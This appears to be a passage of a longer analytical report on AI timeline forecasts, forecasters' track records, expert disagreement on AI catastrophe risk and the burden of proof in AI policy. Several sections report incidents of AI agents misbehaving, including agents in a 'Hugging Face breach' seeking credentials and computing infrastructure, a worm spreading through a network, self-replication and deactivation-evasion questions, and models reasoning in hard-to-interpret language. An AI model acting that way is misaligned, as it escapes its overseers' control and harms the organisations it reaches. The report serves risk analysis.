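The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey of its panel conducted between April 20 and May 11. The institute asked how likely it was that more than half the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, and in what year this would happen if it did. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of their useful non-physical tasks. The system is compared with those professionals' performance in 2025, and it may cost at most five times as much to run as the human labour.

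The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80 percent chance that AGI will be developed. If it is, the median years are 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, and experts gave a 25 percent chance that it happens before 2039. News summaries can easily omit this condition. Someone who held the median expert's views would give AGI a 40 percent chance by 2050, and would reach 50 percent only around 2057.

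Asking whether the panel will agree avoids disputes about who decides that AGI has arrived, but it can cause confusion. In an earlier question about fast and slow progress, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists to predict how the panel would judge the outcome, then presented the answers as ordinary probabilities. A panelist who expects a fifth of the others to call progress "rapid" isn't giving rapid progress a 20 percent chance. According to the discussion of the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, critics pointed out the mistake and the institute revised its report.

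The AI Futures Project's dates are much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. At that point a company would prefer AI researchers alone to a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Their simple extrapolations put the AI researcher's arrival between July 2027 and mid-2028. Their full model gave a median of February 2027 when they kept only the runs that matched METR's estimate of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic.

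These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much, which may turn out to be false. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary worldwide slowdown, with support from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI and opposition from President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. Forecasts that allowed for a slowdown would give later dates.

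*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91 percent of the Anthropic staff surveyed and 39 percent of US adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery* gives the samples as 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults, both from August. When the pollster asked 7,613 adults in September, the public figure was 44 percent. These percentages measure how many people expect such a discovery, not how likely they think it is. If every employee thought it 60 percent likely, the staff figure would be 100 percent.

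Anthropic's staff and the public largely agreed about what AI could already do. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030* reports that about a quarter of each group thought it could design, conduct and publish a scientific study as a qualified professional would. But nine in ten staff expected AI to do research by itself by 2027, compared with 38 percent of the public. Depending on the task, 19 to 40 percent of the public thought AI would never be able to do it, compared with at most 2 percent of staff. Anthropic's employees see more of the technology than other people do, but they also work for a company whose value depends on what investors expect of AI. The survey can't separate the two influences.

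### The missing questions

None of these questions is about whether an AI system will replicate, escape human control or run a military operation by itself. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel has also had a round on security and geopolitics, but the June report covers ability and general impact. Another large survey asked nearly 52,000 Americans about their fears. The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent thinking to AI* reports that rogue AI came last, at 27 percent, compared with 64 percent for job losses. People may worry about something because they think it is likely, because it would be terrible or because it is in the news, so the figure is weak evidence of how probable they think rogue AI is.

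Individual researchers do make predictions about loss of control. *Quickly, There's No Time*, a post on Zvi's blog thezvi, quotes Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project as very worried that humanity might no longer be in control of its future within 3 to 12 months. It also reports a prediction by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano that AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. Neither statement, as quoted there, includes a probability or a rule for deciding whether it came true. An OpenAI employee complained that some people use "no longer in control" to mean extinction and others to mean a gradual loss of influence.

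A useful question would be much narrower, such as how likely it is that, before the end of 2027, a developer or outside evaluator will confirm that an AI system kept a copy of itself running for 30 days on machines nobody had given it. A panel could answer this every few months and would know the result within about a year.

### How the 2022 tournament turned out

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 domain experts and superforecasters answered 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores their answers to the 38 questions with known outcomes, four of which were about AI test results. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what actually happened.

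| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress. The Olympiad question is a real example of the situation faced by the freight company's two forecasters. On the yes-or-no question of whether a system would reach gold, the superforecasters' Brier score is 0.95 and the experts' is 0.84 (lower is better). Had no system reached gold, the scores would have been 0.0005 and 0.007, and the superforecasters would have looked slightly better. In a similar pair of forecasts that is still unresolved, superforecasters gave a 1 percent chance, and experts 9 percent, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom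 will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists.

Experts did better on the AI questions, but across all 38 questions in the tournament, they and the superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individuals in neither group beat simple rules that assumed either no change or a continuation of the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but there was no sign that the median beat trend extrapolation.

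The forecasters were too optimistic about some climate technologies, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. They expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air that year as the machines actually removed.

The institute wanted to know whether the most accurate forecasters held distinctive views about long-term dangers. It found correlations close to zero between accuracy and those views. So far, then, a good record on short-term questions gives little reason to trust someone's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe.

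### The record of AI 2027

AI 2027 made dozens of specific predictions. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own work in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that measurable progress had run at roughly 65 percent of the scenario's pace. At that rate, an event predicted for 20 months after publication would happen after about 31 months. They later raised the figure to about 75 percent, and by August put it at 70 to 90 percent, depending on which measures they used and how they averaged them.

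| Subject | AI 2027 | Outcome, in the authors' view |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software), mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| An AI company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| China's government merges the country's AI projects | Mid-2026 | No sign of it by August 2026 |
| Lag of the best Chinese models | About 6 months | About 4 months on Epoch's index, perhaps more in reality |
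| Leading company secure against criminal gangs and insiders | Mid-2026 | Not yet |

This is a respectable record for a scenario that many readers took for science fiction, but the forecasters graded their own predictions, and their choices affect the result. For instance, METR's 80 percent time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace of the model the forecasters had meant to show, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they published, which contained an error. In August they dropped some older predictions from the comparison, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores. The software test in the table was well behind schedule, so dropping it probably raised the average.

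The most important prediction for loss of control was how much AI would speed up AI research. This was behind schedule in both gradings, partly because the authors had lowered their estimate of the speed-up at the starting point. That assessment changed in November with METR's report on Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculated that the report implied a 1.7-times speed-up from AI, five months ahead of the scenario.

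Naam concludes nearly the opposite, that the original scenario overstated the length of tasks AI can complete in real research by more than a hundredfold. Both comparisons could be right, since AI can speed up researchers without being able to do long tasks alone. Naam also acknowledges that the scenario's forecasters had warned of a gap between METR's scale and real work.

### Two years of revisions

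The AI 2027 team's expected dates have moved back and forth. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* reports that Kokotajlo's median for an explosive acceleration of AI progress slipped from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing the scenario. They kept the story in 2027 because he still thought it the single most likely year, and because changing it would have been annoying. Readers who took 2027 as the team's central estimate misunderstood it, since the most likely year can still have less than an even chance.

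Forecasts continued to move later in late 2025. In November, Marcus wrote in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that AGI would not arrive in 2027 and that national policy rested on a fantasy. In December, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. One major reason was that the group now expected AI to speed up research less before coding was fully automated.

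The forecast dates then moved closer again. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November, Lifland's median for the superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027. These medians refer to different milestones, so they don't form a single series.

Forecasters can reasonably revise their dates in both directions. If they could tell that their next revision would be towards earlier dates, they should already have moved their dates earlier. The size of the revisions is more troubling. When one report can move a careful forecaster's date by three years, both the old date and the new one are much less certain than they sound. Marcus's announcement looks premature for the same reason, though nobody will know whether he was wrong about 2027 until the year ends.

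### An early alarm and a late surprise

In early 2026 some people feared that self-running agents would soon spread out of control. Their example was Clawdbot, a program that lets people run an agent continuously on their own computers. One participant in an online discussion at first thought such agents could spiral out of control within weeks or months, but soon conceded that this was probably wrong. The agents weren't autonomous enough, the participant said, though they didn't seem far short. Another participant gave less than a 20 percent chance that the problem would cause serious harm in 2026, not counting scams that people started.

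The second participant argued that publicly downloadable models were still poor at long tasks, so dangerous agents would depend on a few companies' models, and those companies could cut them off. This was sensible at the time, but it too would stop holding once downloadable models improved. The University of Toronto's experimental worm later spread through a closed network using a downloadable model from 2025, and no company could switch it off.

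The acceleration at Anthropic surprised people who follow AI progress professionally. According to thezvi, METR's own team had not expected a substantial speed-up, and Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of at most 1.3 times for the year. In August, even the most aggressive of the AI Futures Project's models implied less than a 4 percent chance of a 1.7-times speed-up by November. A forecast of 4 percent for an event that happens has a Brier score of 0.92, close to the worst possible score of 1.

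That score assumes the event happened, which is less certain than a medal at the Mathematical Olympiad. The 1.7 comes from METR's estimate, and METR would not be surprised if the total acceleration, from all causes, were only 1.3 times. If so, the forecasters were nearly right in August and made their mistake in November. Zvi thinks forecasters should have shortened their timelines months earlier, based on what the companies were already saying, but that some are now overreacting. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent.

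### Do the errors lean one way?

Forecasters in 2022 clearly underestimated how fast test results would improve, but later forecasts have erred in both directions. Lifland and Kokotajlo cite a survey in which participants expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified to reach 88 percent by the end of 2025. It reached 81 percent. In spring 2026, forecasters again expected slower progress than occurred. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert expected the longest 80 percent time horizon to grow from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, before the survey had closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. Part of this error came from an outdated starting point, since 1.5 hours was the time horizon of the best model METR had measured, not the best model in existence.

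The same experts seem to have expected a slowdown. Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in just over eight months means a doubling about every seven months, which was METR's old long-run rate. At that pace the horizon would reach 8 hours in autumn 2027, yet the median expert expected it to reach 8 hours in 2030, and the median superforecaster in 2028.

AI has also progressed faster in mathematics than the panel probably expected. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. About a year later, in November 2026, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems. The forecast will score reasonably well because it was above 50 percent. But if the experts had spread that probability evenly over the 15 years, they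 would have given the first year only about 4 percent.

Real-world effects don't always lag behind test results. The survey that overestimated the 2025 coding score also underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by about half. Revenue can grow quickly even when agents often fail, because an unreliable tool can still be worth paying for. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 30 percent of their team's computing power.

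Overestimates have been more common where something besides AI ability had to change. For example, China's government did not merge the country's AI projects by the predicted date, and always-on agents did not get out of control within months. Overestimates can also be large. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* analyses older forecasts from Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions. It found that when a forecast was too optimistic, the result usually fell below the forecaster's 10th percentile. For a well-calibrated forecaster, results between the 10th and 50th percentiles should be four times as common as results below the 10th.

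Companies' own targets are a poor guide to either kind of error. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI met its goal of building an automated research intern by September 2026, a year after setting it. The intern is a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. OpenAI set the target, did the work and judged the result. In October its agents still failed about two-thirds of four- to eight-hour tasks, so whether OpenAI met the goal depends on how often an intern has to succeed.

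The sample is too small to give a reliable correction, especially since one unusually strong model can make many forecasts look too slow at once. Still, evaluators who use expert forecasts to decide how long an inability argument will last should allow for the possibility that the ability arrives well before the median forecast date. They have less reason to assume that a disaster will immediately follow.

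## Why experts read the same evidence differently

Experts who agree about what AI can do often disagree about how dangerous it is. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 22 people on opposite sides of this dispute to work out what would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger et al., 2024) calls the project an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents try to agree beforehand on which evidence should change each person's mind.

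### Two months of argument

The 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1 percent in the institute's 2022 tournament. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field, and staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study, helped choose them. The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse that kept either the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

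Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They debated online and in moderated calls, where each side had to summarize the other's view. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. Little of even this small convergence came from the debate. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three gave the policy response to AI as their reason.

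Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the result, because each group could list the other's best arguments much as the other would have. They also largely agreed on how capable AI would eventually become, with both giving about a 90 percent chance that it would outperform people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields by 2100. They differed over how soon that capability would lead AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median date was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Their estimates of the chance that AI would cause extinction or some other severe harm within the next thousand years were fairly close, at 40 and 30 percent respectively.

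### The questions that might have changed their minds

The participants and organizers came up with about 250 questions that might settle part of the dispute by 2030. For the most promising questions, each participant estimated how likely the event in question was and how likely a catastrophe would be if that event happened. Each pair of figures in the table gives the concerned group's median first and the sceptics' second.

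| Event by 2030 | Chance it happens | Risk if it does | Risk if it doesn't | Position in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An evaluator finds that AI can replicate, acquire resources and evade deactivation | 25% / 1% | 25% / 1% | 23% / 0.1% | Open |
| A developer disables an AI system that cost at least $10 million after it seeks power | 30% / 5% | 30% / 0.2% | 18% / 0.12% | Arguably met |
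| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% / 3% | 6% / 0.1% | 32% / 0.1% | Open |
| The median superforecaster gives at least 5% for extinction | 30% / 5% | 28% / 1% | 17% / 0.02% | Depends on a forecast in 2030 |
| The computing power needed for a top result falls 100-fold in a month | 15% / 2% | 32% / 0.3% | 23% / 0.1% | Open |
| An enforced international pause lasts at least six months | 5% / 3% | 9% / 0.09% | 22% / 0.1% | No such agreement |
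| AI solves novel mathematical problems | 10% / 20% | 20% / 0.12% | 24% / 0.1% | AI has solved several open problems |

Answering the question about replication would narrow the disagreement more than answering any other, but only slightly. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that, for a typical pair with a concerned participant at 22.9 percent and a sceptic at 0.2 percent, the answer would close the gap by about 1.2 points, or 5 percent. Most of that reduction would come from a negative answer. If evaluators did find the ability, the gap would widen, because the concerned participant would rise to 30.5 percent and the sceptic only to 0.22 percent.

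The median sceptic would have reacted more strongly, raising their estimate from 0.1 to 1 percent, but thought the finding very unlikely. A low starting estimate also limits how much sceptics can expect to change their minds. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1 percent can't, without contradicting themselves, give more than a 10 percent chance of later raising it to 1 percent, because 10 percent of 1 percent is already 0.1 percent.

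Some concerned participants thought a finding that AI can replicate would mean danger was closer, while others would have been reassured that evaluators had caught the ability in time. The group's median probability for the finding also varied, from 40 percent when participants spent ten minutes on the question to 25 percent when they spent an hour on a slightly different wording. With only 11 people in each group, small differences in the table mean little.

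No evaluator has yet reported all three abilities in the replication question. In early 2026, METR found that small rogue deployments were plausible but highly robust ones were not, which is less than the question requires. The question about disabling a power-seeking system is closer to an answer. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI locked away its research model. OpenAI describes the model in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so it almost certainly cost more than $10 million. Many of the model's agents had aimed to obtain credentials and computing infrastructure for general use. Whether that counts as seeking power depends largely on what one already believes about AI. Rosenberg and colleagues had anticipated this problem, noting that sceptics might expect most positive answers to be only technically true.

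Paul Christiano, one of the five named alignment researchers, puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can, and calls the risk exceptionally high even with realistic policies (*One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano, 2026). Way Into AI's *What mattered · week 47* (2026) quotes his estimate for the coming year as "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". A takeover could leave people alive, so he isn't estimating the same outcome as the study, but his figures don't suggest that he has become less worried. It would make no difference to the median sceptic if he had become less worried. Each group's most informative question was whether people it already trusted would change their minds.

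Better AI may not settle the argument. On the mathematics question, both groups thought success was unlikely and said it would hardly affect their estimates.

### AI as normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology*, which the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, describes AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and argues that this requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. By "normal" they mean something like electricity or the internet, so they expect AI to transform society. But in Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan says the change will take decades because there are so many bottlenecks between ability and impact. An essay they list in *At a glance* denies that any capability threshold will lead to sudden impacts. If they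 are right, an evaluator learns more from what people let an AI system do than from how capable it is.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, apply this to the year's breaches. They distinguish alignment, which aims to give models the right goals, from control, which limits and monitors what agents can do whatever their goals. They expect extra money to achieve more if spent on control. They argue that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face breach, though controlling more capable agents remains unsolved. They don't regard a rogue agent as catastrophic in itself, and would rather identify specific dangers, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and military AI, and build defences against each.

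They also admit that they paid too little attention to risks that arise while companies develop and test models, were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how fast AI could improve in particular fields such as hacking. However, they think one of their main predictions, which they call the continuity hypothesis, has held up. They see support for it in the fact that rogue behaviour became public while agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done.

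Their first admission weakens the original argument more than the other two do. A hospital may take years to trust a new AI system, which gives people time to find its faults. But an AI company can put a new model to work on its own code as soon as training ends. Slow adoption therefore offers the least protection inside AI companies, where Daniel Kokotajlo expects the danger to begin.

### Automated research and several thresholds at once

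Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, told senators in September that companies could put "AIs in charge of making the AIs that make the AIs", as Liu reports. His group's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) has three stages. In the first, AI automates coding. In the second, it automates research taste (judging which experiments are worth running). In the third, it drives an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of AI speeds up work on the next.

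Suppose three danger thresholds are 12, 24 and 36 months away at today's pace. If automated research makes progress five times as fast, models will pass all three in just over seven months. An evaluator who reports every six months could find no threshold crossed in one report and two crossed in the next. This could happen even if the abilities don't depend on one another, since the same research would be improving all of them.

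The group's latest forecasting model gives very fast progress a lower probability than before, because it now includes the time needed to train AI models with newly discovered methods. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, also adjusts for delays that the forecasting model may omit. He makes a quarter of his simulations take at least six months to get from automated coding to AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

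Ramez Naam thinks the feedback is too weak for an explosion. Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. In a simplified version, each improvement in AI produces a further improvement k times its size. The total gain is then

1 + k + k² + … = 1 / (1 − k)

times the first improvement, provided k is below 1. On Naam's estimate k is now between 0.1 and 0.2, so the loop adds only 11 to 25 percent to any gain. Kokotajlo's group expects AI's contribution to keep growing as it automates more of the work, which amounts to saying that k will rise. Naam acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be the next to do so.

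The two camps share some expectations. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor, 2025), written jointly by people from both camps, predicts that AI will probably reach the top of existing benchmarks by 2028 but still fail at some routine tasks through at least 2029. The agreement applies only until strong AGI arrives, and Kokotajlo's group now expects major steps towards it in 2027.

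### From checkable tasks to judgement

Both sides know that AI does best on tasks where a computer can check the answer, but they disagree about how much its performance there reveals about other tasks. Halstead cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans in research taste on checkable tasks, and takes them as a reason to expect automated coding sooner. In a paper described by the Berkman Klein Center (2026), Kapoor, Narayanan and others propose that developers measure reliability separately from accuracy because reliability has lagged behind.

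A test with known answers can show whether a model picks experiments that work, but not whether it would notice halfway through a project that the question was a poor one. The agents that tried to answer the questions of two unpublished papers failed in much this way, which supports the sceptics for now. But AI research may need less of this judgement than other work. Companies measure much of their progress with automatic tests, so agents could try thousands of ideas and keep whatever raised the score. A rogue agent that had to deceive a hosting firm couldn't practise this way without risking discovery. Research could therefore speed up well before agents became good at surviving on their own. Halstead himself thinks weaknesses in models' reasoning about evidence, or in their alignment, might slow the automation of coding.

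### Whether human opposition is a separate hurdle

Kapoor and Narayanan think people's response is a large part of what keeps AI safe. They regard society's fierce reaction to the 2026 incidents, which did little harm, as a sign that it can correct course. Christiano is much more pessimistic. He argues that the Hugging Face breach unfolded almost as a takeover attempt would, except that the agents didn't see humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely. He also thinks shutting down a hostile AI would be harder than it sounds, given the advantages it might have in hacking, persuasion, robotics and new weapons.

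Experts disagree about how close an agent that can copy itself is to surviving a determined search. It may still be far off if evading removal takes separate skills, but if the skills that get an agent into a network also help it hide there, it may gain both abilities at about the same time. Neither side has direct evidence, because none of the published replication experiments pitted agents against people who were trying to remove them.

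The continuity hypothesis also depends on failures staying visible. Senator Ruben Gallego asked Marius Hobbhahn, head of Apollo Research, how long it would be before AI communicated in a form that people could no longer clearly interpret. According to Liu, Hobbhahn answered "Minus 12 months", because researchers had already seen an OpenAI model reason partly in language they couldn't fully understand. Investigators also have network records, so such agents couldn't necessarily hide from them, but much of what we know about the agents' motives at Hugging Face comes from reasoning they wrote in plain English.

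In *What if We're Already "Solving" Alignment?* (2026), Richard Hanania compares most of the worrying incidents to crash tests of cars without seatbelts or airbags. The comparison is a good reason not to assume that ordinary products would misbehave as often as these agents did. But it doesn't account for the failure to contain the tests, since a crash test stays on a closed track and these agents reached other companies.

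### How much weight unreleased models deserve

Most of the evidence for rapid acceleration concerns models that outsiders can't use. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, notes that METR's heavily redacted estimate for Anthropic appeared shortly before the company went public at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion. Such a company gains if investors believe its AI is improving itself. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* describes how people draw opposite conclusions from developers' warnings. Some think the warnings must be serious because insiders make them, while others suspect that the companies want an excuse to spend less.

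These are good reasons to discount what a company says about its own models, but not to ignore the models. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that AI research will be automated almost entirely out of public view, so people who count only public evidence would learn of it late. OpenAI's internal research model supplied most of the agents in the Hugging Face breach, and an assessment limited to released models would not have covered that model. But it was about the same size as a public one, so the breach isn't evidence that companies are hiding something vastly more capable. METR's finding deserves more weight than a company's own statement but less than a result that others could check.

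### Who has to prove what

These disputes rest on a choice about what to assume when evidence is missing. In Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control'*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell asks the companies, "How do we retain power forever over entities far more powerful than ourselves?" This puts the burden of proof on developers, whose systems would count as dangerous until they had shown otherwise. Many sceptics in the 2023 study put it on those who argue that the systems are dangerous, and gave theoretical arguments little weight without real examples.

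Developers can't meet a strict version of Russell's demand by testing. If a system completes n independent trials without a catastrophe, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95 percent confidence. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about 3 million realistic trials without a catastrophe. Unless regulators say what other proof they would accept, "dangerous until shown safe" amounts to a ban.

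A ban would also have drawbacks. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* argues that hampering AI could deprive people of tools against other threats, such as vaccines against engineered viruses. At the September hearing, Senators Gary Peters and Joni Ernst worried that China would not slow down if the United States did. But Gallego doubted that China's government, which restricts the internet so severely, would let rogue agents operate unchecked.

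"No alarm without evidence" has a different weakness. Finding nothing is reassuring only to the extent that the search was good. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the freight company's agent could keep a hidden copy running.

| Chance that the search would detect the ability | Remaining chance of the ability if the search finds nothing |
| --- | --- |
| 95% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
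| 10% | 9.1% |

A poor search should leave the evaluator nearly as worried as before. The rule therefore works only if someone capable is looking, has access to the newest models and can publish what they find. It also assumes that people can recover from whatever event provides the first clear evidence, but Common Dreams' *The Gordian Knot of AI Alignment* says that existential harms "cannot be paid for after the fact".

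Kapoor and Narayanan's proposal to make companies liable for their agents avoids part of this choice, because a company that expects to pay for damage has a reason to take precautions before anyone proves they are necessary. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, urged senators to consider strict liability, which doesn't require proof of fault, when agents kill or injure people or damage critical infrastructure. But a company can't pay more than it is worth. Even with a value of $1.4 trillion, Anthropic could cover a $30 billion disaster but not the collapse of civilization, so liability deters too little in the worst cases. The stricter burden makes more sense for those cases, provided regulators specify a standard developers can meet.

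The two sides may also disagree less about policy than about probability. One sceptic in the study said that a 1 percent chance of AI killing 60 percent of humanity should lead to the same policies as a 25 percent chance. Even the sceptics' final median of 0.12 percent implies about 10 million expected deaths, compared with 1.6 billion for the concerned group. Narayanan and Kapoor would object to this arithmetic, having argued in 2024 that such probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy. Yet they too call for urgent action, including standards for how AI companies govern themselves, which they see as a key way to pace frontier AI development. In a joint statement that Clark reproduces, signatories including chief scientists and co-founders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.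 Developing those tools would cost far less than a pause, and a government could do it before deciding which side is right.
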